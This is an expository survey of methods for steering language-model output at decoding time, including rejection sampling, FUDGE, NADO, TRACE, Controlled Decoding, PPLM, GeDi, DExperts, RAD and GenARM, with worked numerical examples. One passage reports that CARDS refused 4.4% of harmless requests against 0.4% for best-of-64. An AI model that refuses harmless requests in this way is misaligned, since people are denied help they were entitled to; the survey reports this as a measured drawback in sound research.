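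*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports using a scorer with 7 billion parameters to cut computation on mathematics problems by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without losing accuracy.

Early rejection is irreversible, so it can discard a good beginning along with a bad continuation. In *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to save the beginning. Their method ranks the candidates, keeps the best, drops the worst and repairs those in between by finding the first point where the score falls and rewriting everything after it at a higher temperature. They estimate that plain rejection sampling needs 1.28 to 1.36 times as many samples as their method to find an acceptable answer, meaning one that the reward model ranks highly, even if it isn't correct.

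How far to trust the scorer depended on the task. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Pu and colleagues did best by ranking each repaired text against all the others. On graduate-level science questions, where the scorer was noisier, this gave 29.7% accuracy, while checking only that the repair had improved the text's own score gave 32.4%. They also warn that rewriting text to raise its score gives the reward model's biases more influence than selecting among finished samples does.

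### Accepting text one segment at a time

Segment-level rejection filters text during generation. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) introduces CARDS, in which the base model writes a short segment and a reward model scores the text so far. If the score is too low, the program discards that segment and draws another; otherwise it moves on. CARDS ends a segment where the base model is uncertain about the next token.

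*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* compared CARDS with best-of-64 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. CARDS was 2.2 to 3.8 times as fast on three sets of tasks, and its failure rate on the attacks described above, 35.6%, was nearly the same. But it refused 4.4% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64. Working in pieces also doesn't always save time. A method that searches over chunks of text took longer than best-of-64 on all three sets of tasks and had a similar failure rate.

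Uncertainty may also be a poor guide to where to check, because a model can be confidently wrong. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks after every fixed number of tokens. Fixed-length segments also suit servers that handle many requests together, because when lengths vary, some requests have to wait for the longest segment to finish. With 64 requests at a time and a check every 15 tokens, STARS produced 185 accepted tokens per second, compared with 120.5 for CARDS and 210 for ordinary sampling. Each rejection discarded 15 tokens, compared with an average of 45.2 for CARDS.

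The quality results are less impressive. With GPT-4o as judge, STARS won or tied 60.2% of comparisons against ordinary sampling from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and CARDS won or tied 64.5%. In the speed test, Quamar and colleagues report win rates of only 51.2% and 51.5%, where 50% would mean no improvement.

A hard threshold on partial text also changes which texts can appear. In the two-word example, suppose the scorer correctly estimates a 90% chance of a safe ending after A and a 10% chance after B. With a threshold of 0.5, the program always rejects B, so it never produces "B, safe", which makes up a tenth of the whole-text filter's output. Checking only the first word also leaves one text in ten unsafe, because A still has a 10% chance of an unsafe ending.

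Another method accepts each piece with a probability that depends on its score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a version that works on single tokens. The program draws a token from the base model and keeps it with probability proportional to the predicted value of the text up to and including that token. If it rejects the token, it draws again from the same prefix. This is equivalent to multiplying every next-token probability by the corresponding predicted value and rescaling, which is a form of steering.

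## Steering each token by the predicted outcome of the whole text

Steering can reproduce a rejection filter exactly, without discarding any drafts, if each next-token probability is multiplied by the true chance that the classifier will accept the finished text once that token is added, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The steered model then produces each text with the same probability as the filter. Nobody can compute the true chance of acceptance for a real language model, so the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

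### Bayes' rule at every token

Let s be the prefix so far, and let V(s) be the probability that the classifier will accept the finished text if the base model writes the rest. Before the first token, V is the acceptance rate Z. For a finished text, V is 1 if the classifier accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't.

Take a candidate next token, w. There are two ways to work out the probability that w comes next and the classifier later accepts the text. The base model writes w with probability p(w | s) and then reaches an accepted text with probability V(sw), so the answer is p(w | s) × V(sw). Alternatively, start from V(s), the total probability of acceptance, and multiply it by the share of those accepted texts in which w comes next. That share is the probability that steering needs. Setting the two expressions equal gives

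p(w | s, accepted) = p(w | s) × V(sw) / V(s).

This is Bayes' rule. V(s) is the same for every candidate, so a program can leave it out and rescale the products to sum to one. Rescaling also cancels any error that multiplies every candidate's estimate by the same factor, so estimates that were all half the true value would still give the correct token probabilities.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Writing V₀ for the value before the first token, V₁ for the value after it, and so on, the steered probability of text x is

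p(x) × (V₁/V₀) × (V₂/V₁) × … × (Vₙ/Vₙ₋₁) = p(x) × Vₙ/V₀.

The values between V₀ and Vₙ cancel. V₀ is Z, and Vₙ is 1 for an accepted text and 0 for a rejected one. An accepted text therefore has probability p(x)/Z, the same as under the filter, and a rejected text never appears. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same ratio and shows that no other set of next-token probabilities gives this distribution.

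In the two-word example, V is 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The probability of A rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and that of B falls to 0.1. At the second word, the unsafe ending has a value of 0, so the model always generates the safe one. It therefore produces "A, safe" 90% of the time and "B, safe" 10% of the time, as the filter does. The divergence from the base model also equals the filter's 0.693 nats, with 0.368 from the first word and an average of 0.325 from the ending.

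The filter took two drafts on average to produce a text that passed, while steering takes one. Only one draft in 435 passed when the text had to contain "amazing", so steering with an exact predictor would avoid an average of 434 drafts for each accepted text.

### Why nobody has the exact predictor

V(s) is a sum over every possible continuation of the text, each weighted by its probability under the base model. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *TRACE Back from the Future* that the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the text. The same obstacle prevents anyone from calculating exactly how many of a model's texts contain an insult, and steering requires a separate sum for each candidate token at each step. An exact predictor would also have to output Z before the first token, and one can usually only estimate Z by sampling.

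Sampling could estimate V too. The base model would finish the text many times from each candidate token, and V would be estimated as the fraction of those texts the classifier accepted. But if the true chance is one in 435, the classifier will reject all of a hundred continuations 79% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Sampling a hundred continuations for each of 200 candidates also means generating 20,000 texts to choose a single token, which is far more work than filtering. Practical methods therefore train a model to estimate V from the prefix.

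### FUDGE

The best-known version of this method is *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation), by Yang and Klein (2021). They start by observing that rejection sampling solves the problem in principle but may be highly inefficient in practice.

The predictor is trained on every prefix of a text, each labelled with the outcome of the whole text. A formal sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve training examples, all labelled "formal", including one that consists only of the first word. A first word like "The" is neither formal nor informal, but its labels are still useful because the same prefix appears in other texts with other endings, and a classifier trained on conflicting labels does best by predicting how often each label occurs. In the two-word example, 90% of the texts that begin with A are labelled "safe", so the predictor learns to output 0.9 for A.

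At each step, the program appends each of the base model's 200 most probable tokens to the prefix and uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a good outcome. It adds the logarithm of that chance to the token's logit, which multiplies the token's weight by the chance. Suppose the prefix is "So long and thanks for", with the earlier probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the predicted chances of a formal text are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, multiplying each probability by its chance and rescaling gives 0.22, 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, so "the" replaces "all" as the most probable token.

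The predictor can be much smaller than the base model. Yang and Klein used LSTMs, an older and lighter kind of neural network. FUDGE needs only the base model's logits, whereas PPLM computes gradients through the model. Generating 420 texts took 15 minutes with FUDGE and a few hours with PPLM.

The hardest test was poetry. GPT-2 was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. A rule-based checker decided whether each line met these requirements.

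| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

The checker relies on a modern pronouncing dictionary, so it marks Shakespeare's archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes (bottom row) as failures, and Yang and Klein warn against taking the near-tie seriously. The quality scores have a similar bias, because the models that produce them were trained mainly on modern English. Among the automatic methods, FUDGE had the highest success rate, but its perplexity was well above the base model's.

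One of FUDGE's successes shows the benefit of looking ahead. The first line ended in "fear", and FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The line had seven syllables after "That's". Adding "clear" next would have made sense and rhymed, but left the line two syllables short. Adding "pretty" first made "clear" the tenth syllable.

Yang and Klein trained the predictors on ten million texts sampled from GPT-2. These contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single predictor for the whole task would have had almost no positive examples to learn from. They instead trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which is common enough in ordinary text, and added the logarithms of the three predicted probabilities. This is valid only if the three properties are independent given the prefix, which Yang and Klein describe as roughly true.

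The second test steered texts toward topics such as space, politics and religion. As in PPLM's tests, the program had a list of words for each topic, but Yang and Klein scored each text by how many related words it used that were not on the list. FUDGE averaged 0.59 of these per text, compared with 0.48 for PPLM and 0.22 for GPT-2 alone. Simple weighted decoding averaged 0.14, because it often repeated words from the list. Human raters who compared FUDGE with PPLM judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic, with similar fluency.

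In the third test, FUDGE steered a Spanish–English translation system towards formal English. The average formality score rose only from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9, because it lost much of the meaning.

Yang and Klein say that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute. The predictor only approximates V, and a token outside the top 200 can't appear even if it is the only one that leads to a good ending. In the couplet test, 56% of the lines still failed. When an exact checker exists, an operator could run it on the steered texts and draw again after each failure, which would take at least 2.3 drafts per couplet on average. Yang and Klein expect such a step to improve quality, but they didn't test it thoroughly.

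### Training on the base model's own texts

V depends on the base model as well as the classifier, because it describes what that model would write next. Labels on human-written texts show how people tend to continue a prefix, which may be quite different. Meng and colleagues criticize FUDGE for multiplying probabilities from two different sources of text. This objection is fair for the translation experiment, where the predictor learned formality from a separate collection of English sentences, but it doesn't apply to the couplet and topic experiments, where GPT-2 itself wrote the training texts.

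NADO (short for neurally-decomposed oracle) always trains on samples from the base model. The "oracle" is any program or classifier that labels a finished text yes or no. The base model generates many texts, the oracle labels them, and the predictor trains on every prefix, as in FUDGE.

NADO also trains the predictor to be consistent with itself. The true V of a prefix equals the average V after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the two-word example, the starting value of 0.5 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. A trained predictor may not satisfy this, so NADO penalizes deviations. Meng and colleagues justify the penalty theoretically by bounding the KL divergence between the filter's distribution and the steered one. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, the divergence for a text of L tokens is below (2L + 2) × ln δ. If the predictor is also perfectly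 consistent, the bound is 2 × ln δ, whatever the length. With errors of up to 10% and a text of 100 tokens, these bounds are 19 nats and 0.19 nats.

Rare attributes are a problem here too, because the base model's samples then contain hardly any positive examples. NADO uses importance sampling to address this. It steers the base model with a partly trained predictor so that more texts pass, then weights each text by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the steered model. This provides many more positive examples without changing the training target.

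Meng and colleagues tested this on the task of writing a sentence that contains a given set of words. They used a GPT-2 model that never saw the words, so all the information about them had to come through the predictor. The model's sentences included 8.5% of the required words without NADO and 96.1% with it.

Meng and colleagues also repeated the translation experiment with the same formality classifier. NADO's best BLEU score was 21.0, with formality at 0.53, compared with 18.0 and 0.51 for FUDGE. They attribute the gain to training on the base model's own texts. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because NADO's predictor also takes the Spanish sentence as input, while FUDGE's takes only the English written so far.

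### An exact sum over a simpler model

FUDGE and NADO keep the true base model in the definition of V and approximate the sum. TRACE, from Weng and colleagues, replaces the base model in that definition with a simpler one for which the sum can be computed exactly. The base model still proposes the tokens, and the simpler model only predicts the outcome of choosing each one.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each step, it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. That state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Weng and colleagues train the HMM once on samples from the base model to match the base model's statistics as closely as possible.

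The classifier has to be simple too. TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying the weights of its tokens. Since both the HMM and the score break down into single steps, a program can start at the end of the text and work backwards. For each state, it calculates the average score of the remaining tokens from the averages for one step later. It does this once and reuses the results for every text.

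Suppose an HMM has a calm state and an angry state and never switches between them. It produces a rude word 1% of the time in the calm state and 20% of the time in the angry one. Rude words have a weight of 0 and all other words a weight of 1. With ten words to go, the chance of avoiding rude words is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, in the calm state and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, in the angry state. TRACE would therefore penalize a next word that makes the angry state more likely, even if the word itself is polite.

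Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. With GPT-2 Large, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 25.4% to 2.6%. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 27.5, and generation took about 1.1 times as long. Training a classifier for a new attribute took seconds because the HMM stays the same.

Most of the figures for rival methods in that comparison come from earlier papers, and some look doubtful, such as those showing PPLM doubling the base model's toxicity. The comparison with DPO, a method that retrains the model on preferences, is more reliable because Weng and colleagues ran it themselves. DPO reached the same 2.6%, but its continuations were much less varied, with an entropy of 39.5 compared with 52.5 for TRACE and 52.1 for the base model. Steering towards the conditional distribution should preserve variety,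 as TRACE did.

TRACE's classifier is a serious limitation for some attributes. It multiplies token weights, so it ignores word order and gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. It also can't recognize an insult like "What a brave haircut" without penalizing harmless uses of the same words. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity better than theirs does, but argue that an exact sum with a crude classifier can still outperform a rough estimate with a good one. TRACE's performance also depends on the HMM. For Gemma-2B, training the HMM on ten million samples instead of one million reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 3% to 2%.

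### From a yes or no to a reward

With a graded reward there is no set of accepted texts to restrict the model to, so the target needs another definition. The usual one comes from the reinforcement learning that developers use to train chat models. It seeks the distribution q that maximizes

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p),

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model p.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is essential. Without it, the best possible q puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie, because any other text would lower the average reward. This would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, though people rarely want a model that always gives the same answer.

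With the penalty, the solution is the tilted distribution that soft best-of-n approaches:

p*(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / C,

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also includes, is short. Rearranging the definition of p* gives r(x) = β log C + β log(p*(x)/p(x)). Putting this into the objective and averaging under q leaves

β log C − β × KL(q‖p*).

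The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum.

Filtering also multiplies the base probability of each text by a factor. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Instead of e^(r(x)/β), the factor is 0 if the text contains a curse and 1 if it doesn't, which gives the base distribution conditional on the text containing no curse. They conclude that choosing a target distribution and finding a way to sample from it are separate problems. Retraining, steering and filtering can all have the same target distribution, and each can fail because the target is wrong or because the method doesn't sample from it accurately.

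Steering towards p* requires a new version of V. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives it for any way of scoring whole texts. The exact factor for a candidate token is the average of e^(r/β) over all the texts the base model could go on to write. If the score is a yes or no instead, that average is the chance of acceptance, and the formula reduces to the one FUDGE uses.

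### Controlled Decoding

Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.) uses a slightly different factor. It predicts the average reward of the base model's continuations and multiplies each token's probability by e^(average reward/β). This factor is usually smaller than the one obtained by computing e^(reward/β) for each continuation and then averaging.

Suppose two next words are equally likely. The first always leads to a reward of 0.5, and the second leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance. If β is set so that a text with reward 1 gets nine times the weight of a text with reward 0, Controlled Decoding gives both words a factor of 3 and picks them equally often. The exact factors are 3 for the first word and (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for the second, so the exact method picks the second word 62.5% of the time. The extra weight is justified because the program can still steer later tokens towards the reward of 1.

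Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against divergence separately at each token, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than an objective for the whole text. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still uses a value function to guide a frozen model in this way.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* describes two ways to train the predictor. CD-FUDGE has the base model write complete answers, scores them and moves the prediction for every prefix towards the final reward. The predictions settle at the average reward, for the same reason that FUDGE's settle at a probability. CD-Q uses the consistency rule from NADO as its main training signal. For an unfinished prefix, it averages the predictor's current estimates after every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and moves the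 prefix's estimate towards that average. Only finished texts need actual rewards. CD-Q can therefore learn from texts that the base model didn't write, although it still needs the base model's probabilities for them.

Both predictors were fairly weak at judging which dialogue was more helpful and harmless. In 63% of held-out pairs of finished answers, they correctly identified the one people preferred, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Steering each token with either predictor gave little improvement over the baselines. The predictors worked much better when the base model generated several short blocks of text and the program kept the block with the highest predicted reward.

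Mudgal and colleagues also tried CD-Q with other base models from Google's PaLM 2 family, without retraining the predictor. It performed about as well as best-of-n, even though V describes one particular base model and a new one should need a new predictor. The models came from the same family, so this doesn't show that a predictor would transfer to an unrelated model.

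## How steering is built in practice

Steering requires a score for every candidate token at every step, and the main designs differ mostly in how they limit the computation this takes. The most direct method appends each token in the vocabulary to the prefix and runs a classifier on the result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that takes 50,000 classifier runs for each token of output. FUDGE reduces this to 200 by scoring only the most probable candidates, and other designs reduce it much further. Researchers developed several of these designs on GPT-2, a family of models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The results from that period are now dated, but later designs reuse the mechanisms.

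### PPLM: editing the stored activations

As a transformer generates text, each layer stores two vectors, called a key and a value, for every earlier token. New tokens depend on the earlier text only through these vectors. PPLM steers the text by changing them.

For each new token, the program runs the model as usual and scores the result with an attribute model. It then works backwards through the network to compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the model's stored vectors would affect the log-probability of the attribute. It shifts the vectors slightly in the direction that raises this probability and repeats the cycle, typically three to ten times in all. It then runs the model with the altered vectors and draws the next token from the new probabilities.

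The attribute model can be very simple. For topics, it is a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to those words as the next token. Raising this total also makes related words more likely. In one sample steered towards science, GPT-2 generated "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", the first word on the list. Weighted decoding can't do this, because it changes only the scores of the listed words. For sentiment, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, applied to the average of GPT-2's output vectors. This classifier is applied one token ahead. That token hasn't been drawn yet, so the program gives GPT-2 a blend of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

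*Plug and Play Language Models* warns that these updates, left unchecked, soon produce unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier. PPLM therefore ties the text to the base model in two ways. The first is a KL term. When the program computes the gradient, it also penalises divergence between the altered next-token distribution and the original one, with a weight of 0.01. The second is a fusion step just before sampling, which combines the two distributions in a weighted geometric mean:

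new probability ∝ (altered probability)^γ × (original probability)^(1 − γ),

with γ usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the altered model gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each, while the original model gave one of them 0.1 and the other 0.0001. With γ at 0.9, the second token ends up with half the weight of the first. The original model thought it a thousand times less likely, so this is a fairly light restraint, and most of the work of keeping the text fluent falls to the small size of the updates and the KL term.

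PPLM needs full access to the model, including its activations and gradients, which rules out almost any model available only through an API. It is also slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2 with ten updates per token, compared with 0.060 seconds for the unsteered model. At those speeds, a 256-token passage would take over 13 minutes instead of about 15 seconds.

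### GeDi: one small model, two labels

GeDi avoids gradients by using a language model as the classifier. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on labelled texts, each starting with a code such as "positive" or "negative". The resulting model is *class-conditional*, meaning that it predicts the next token differently depending on the code. During generation, the program runs it twice on the same prefix, once with each code, and contrasts the two predictions using Bayes' rule. If the classes are equally common, the probability that a text is positive is

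P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / [P(text | positive) + P(text | negative)].

A single run gives the probability of every possible next token, so two runs are enough to classify all 50,000 continuations. An ordinary classifier would have to process each one separately. Krause and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation by a factor of around 10,000.

The contrast also removes whatever the two classes have in common. Suppose the training texts are film reviews, and the model gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.05 with either code, but gives "delicious" 0.04 with the positive code and 0.01 with the negative one. If the prefix is neutral, the text has a 50% chance of being positive after "cinematic" and an 80% chance after "delicious". "Cinematic" gets no advantage, although it is the more likely word under both codes. This allowed GeDi to give book passages a positive tone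 without turning them into film reviews, which the same class-conditional model tended to produce when it generated text directly.

The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the class probability raised to the power ω. With ω at 1, this is the Bayes' rule of the previous section, with GeDi's estimate in place of the true V. Krause and colleagues use larger exponents to steer harder, and later researchers who ran GeDi set ω to 30. GeDi also normalises for length, which weakens the steering. It takes the *t*-th root of the probability of a text of *t* tokens, adjusted by a learned scale. If "delicious" is the tenth token and the scale is 1, normalisation lowers its class probability from 0.8 to 0.535, compared with 0.5 for "cinematic". Raising both to the 30th power gives "delicious" about seven times the weight of "cinematic", instead of over a million times without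 normalisation.

GeDi then filters the candidates by ranking them by class probability and keeping them from the top down until their combined share of the reweighted distribution reaches a minimum, ρ. It also keeps any other token whose class probability exceeds a threshold, τ, because such a token is clearly in the right class. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. In the run with ω at 30, ρ was 0.2 and τ was 0.8, so when no candidate's class probability exceeded 0.8, the filter could remove up to 80% of the reweighted distribution.

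Language models are often worse at classifying text than purpose-built classifiers, so Krause and colleagues trained GeDi's small model both to predict the next token and to assign each complete training text to the correct class. Fine-tuning took less than a day on one GPU. GeDi needs only the base model's next-token probabilities, but both models must divide text into the same tokens. With GeDi steering, the largest GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as without steering but over thirty times faster than with PPLM.

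### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate small models. The *expert* is fine-tuned on wanted text and the *anti-expert* on unwanted text. If z is the base model's list of logits for the next token, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, the program samples from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where α is the control strength. Liu and colleagues set it to 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment.

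Suppose the prefix is "You park like a" and only three words can follow. With α at 2, the calculation might look like this:

| Next word | Base logit | Expert | Anti-expert | Steered logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| local | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| goat | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

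The expert and anti-expert agree about "local", so its logit doesn't change. "Goat" falls from the most probable word to the least probable.

DExperts multiplies each token's weight by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the token's probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert. By Bayes' rule, P⁺/P⁻ is the factor by which the token changes the odds that the text belongs to the wanted class. GeDi instead uses the class probability, which can't exceed 1. If a text is already 99% likely to be positive, a token four times as likely under the positive code as under the negative one raises that only to 99.7%, leaving aside length normalisation, so GeDi barely favours it. With the same ratio and α = 2, DExperts multiplies the token's weight by 16, however positive the text already is.

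The anti-expert can also penalise harmless words that tend to lead to harmful text. Liu and colleagues give the example of the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word, so DExperts shifts probability towards "his".

Subtracting logits can make nonsensical tokens more likely, because both small models may give them tiny and unreliable probabilities. DExperts therefore cuts off the tail of the base model's distribution before it applies the adjustment. Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, here 0.9. Tokens outside that set stay excluded even if the expert gives them a high probability.

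Fine-tuning the largest pair of toxicity models, with 774 million parameters each, took about 16 hours on one GPU, and the smallest pair took about three. With only about 650 toxic comments and roughly three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts reduced toxicity to about the same level as GeDi. DExperts can also work without examples of wanted text if the base model serves as the expert. The formula then becomes (1 + α)z − αz⁻, which at α = 2 triples the base logits, as a temperature of one third would. This version produced noticeably less varied text. Liu and colleagues attribute that to a weaker contrast between the models, though the lower effective temperature may also contribute.

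Generating a continuation of at most 20 tokens took GPT-2 Large 0.094 seconds on its own, 0.186 seconds with the small DExperts pair and 0.334 seconds with the large one. GeDi took 0.276 seconds and PPLM took 25.39 seconds.

DExperts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could reach only through OpenAI's API. The API returned the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, so they steered within those 100. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, a drop similar to GPT-2's.

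### Scoring the candidates with an outside classifier

GeDi and DExperts both require fine-tuning a language model for each attribute. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) introduces CAIF, which instead uses ready-made classifiers that are easy to download, and needs no training if a suitable one exists. CAIF appends each of the 100 most probable tokens to the prefix, classifies each result and multiplies the token's probability by the classifier's output raised to a power, α. It then samples from the 20 tokens with the highest reweighted probabilities.

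The exponent can be negative when the goal is to avoid toxicity. If x is the predicted chance that a text is toxic, Sitdikov and colleagues got better results by multiplying by x to a negative power than by the more natural choice, (1 − x)^α. They used a power of −5 in their main tests. For two candidates with toxicity scores of 0.01 and 0.1, (1 − x)⁵ gives the first 1.6 times the weight of the second, while x⁻⁵ gives it 100,000 times the weight. So the method depends heavily on how well the classifier ranks texts it already considers harmless.

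CAIF slows down as the text gets longer. Many classifiers use context on both sides of each word, so the program has to process the whole text again after each new token. CAIF was faster than GeDi and DExperts for texts of up to 20 tokens, but became slower than both as the texts got longer. To save time, Sitdikov and colleagues also tried steering only where the base model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A threshold that left about half of the steps unsteered barely changed the toxicity results.

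*Reward-Augmented Decoding*, or RAD, solves the length problem with a reward model that processes text only from left to right. Its vectors for earlier tokens stay valid when a new token arrives, so the program can store and reuse them. For a text of 100 tokens with 20 candidates at each step, a model that starts over for each candidate processes about 101,000 tokens, while RAD's processes 2,000. Storing vectors for every candidate takes more memory, and *Reward-Augmented Decoding* notes that copying them slows generation.

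RAD trains its reward model on every prefix of a labelled text to predict the final label, as FUDGE does, but weights each prefix in proportion to its position. The twentieth prefix counts twenty times as much as the first, which is sensible because the first word is weak evidence of the label. The training texts are comments and reviews written by people rather than by the base model, a drawback that NADO avoids. RAD also multiplies each token's weight by *e* raised to the control strength times the reward, whereas FUDGE multiplies it by the predicted chance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the control strengths in the experiments ran from 10 to 500. At a strength of 100, a token whose predicted reward is 0.1 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight.

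The reward model in Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) was a small GPT-2, which shares a tokenizer with the larger GPT-2 models but not with Meta's LLaMA. At a control strength of 100, RAD cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 25.7% to 0.5% for GPT-2 Large, but only from 21.2% to 7.2% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* suggests that splitting the same text in unfamiliar ways distorted the reward model's scores, and recommends using a reward model from the same family as the base model.

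*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied this approach to chat models and human preferences. ARGS appends each of the *k* most probable tokens to the prefix and scores the result with a reward model. It multiplies this reward by a weight *w* and adds it to the base model's score for the token. It then picks the token with the highest total or samples from the totals with softmax. ARGS works with a standard reward model and needs no further training, but such a model is built to score complete answers, and ARGS uses it on partial ones.

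With greedy selection, *k* = 10 and *w* = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward on a set of chat prompts by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding. The same reward model did both the steering and the scoring, so this is weak evidence of better answers. GPT-4, acting as a separate judge, preferred ARGS or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons. At larger weights, even the reward eventually began to fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately but make the answer as a whole worse, as one would expect from a scorer that doesn't look ahead. Raising *k* from 10 to 40 made little difference.

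### GenARM: rewards for all tokens at once

Autoregressive reward models combine GeDi's efficiency with training on human preferences. *GenARM* builds the reward model as a language model, πᵣ, and defines the reward of an answer as the sum of the log-probabilities that πᵣ gives to its tokens. Each token therefore has its own reward, and a single run of πᵣ gives the rewards of all possible next tokens. The program samples the next token with probability proportional to

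p(w | s) × πᵣ(w | s)^(1/β),

where s is the prefix, w the candidate token and p the base model. The formula resembles DExperts with an expert and no anti-expert.

Training uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It adds up the token rewards in each answer and adjusts πᵣ to make the preferred answer's total higher than the other's. Nobody labels individual tokens, but in one test, a model trained on harmlessness data gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel" in two answers about how to deal with people who disagree.

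*GenARM* proves that πᵣ can represent any reward that an ordinary reward model could, even though its rewards must behave like log-probabilities. Subtracting the right constant for each prompt turns any reward function into the logarithm of a probability distribution, and this constant affects neither the preferences between answers nor the tilted distribution.

However, the proof concerns rewards for complete answers, and sampling token by token isn't guaranteed to produce the tilted distribution. In the two-word example, suppose safe texts should get nine times the weight of unsafe ones, with β = 1. The tilted distribution is then 90% safe. A perfectly trained πᵣ gives the first words A and B the same reward because each can lead to one safe text and one unsafe text, even though the base model usually ends safely after A and unsafely after B. GenARM would therefore choose A only half the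 time. It would then write a safe ending 99% of the time after A but 50% of the time after B, for a total of 74%. The token rewards reflect all possible continuations but weight them equally, whereas the exact factor weights them by how likely the base model is to write them. A real πᵣ is not perfectly trained and could do better or worse.

GenARM can use a small reward model to steer a much larger base model, for example 7 billion parameters steering 70 billion. It can also combine several reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and users can change the balance between them without retraining, but each objective adds another model to run. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate models with a single one that it adjusts to the user's chosen balance. *UniARM* (2026) is another attempt to serve several objectives with one reward model.

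### Intervening at only a few positions

CAIF's experiment with entropy suggested that many steps don't need steering. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization*, a 2026 method, takes this further with chat models. The base model writes normally until its entropy exceeds a threshold. The program then uses the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the tokens to estimate how each token in the vocabulary would change the reward. It inserts the most promising one, called a nudging token, and the base model continues from there.

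When the entropy next exceeds the threshold, the program revises the segment it has just finished. It recomputes the gradient with that segment included, picks a new nudging token and has the base model rewrite the segment from that token. It repeats this a few times and keeps the version with the highest reward. The method combines steering with reranking, and without the gradients it would be best-of-n applied to segments.

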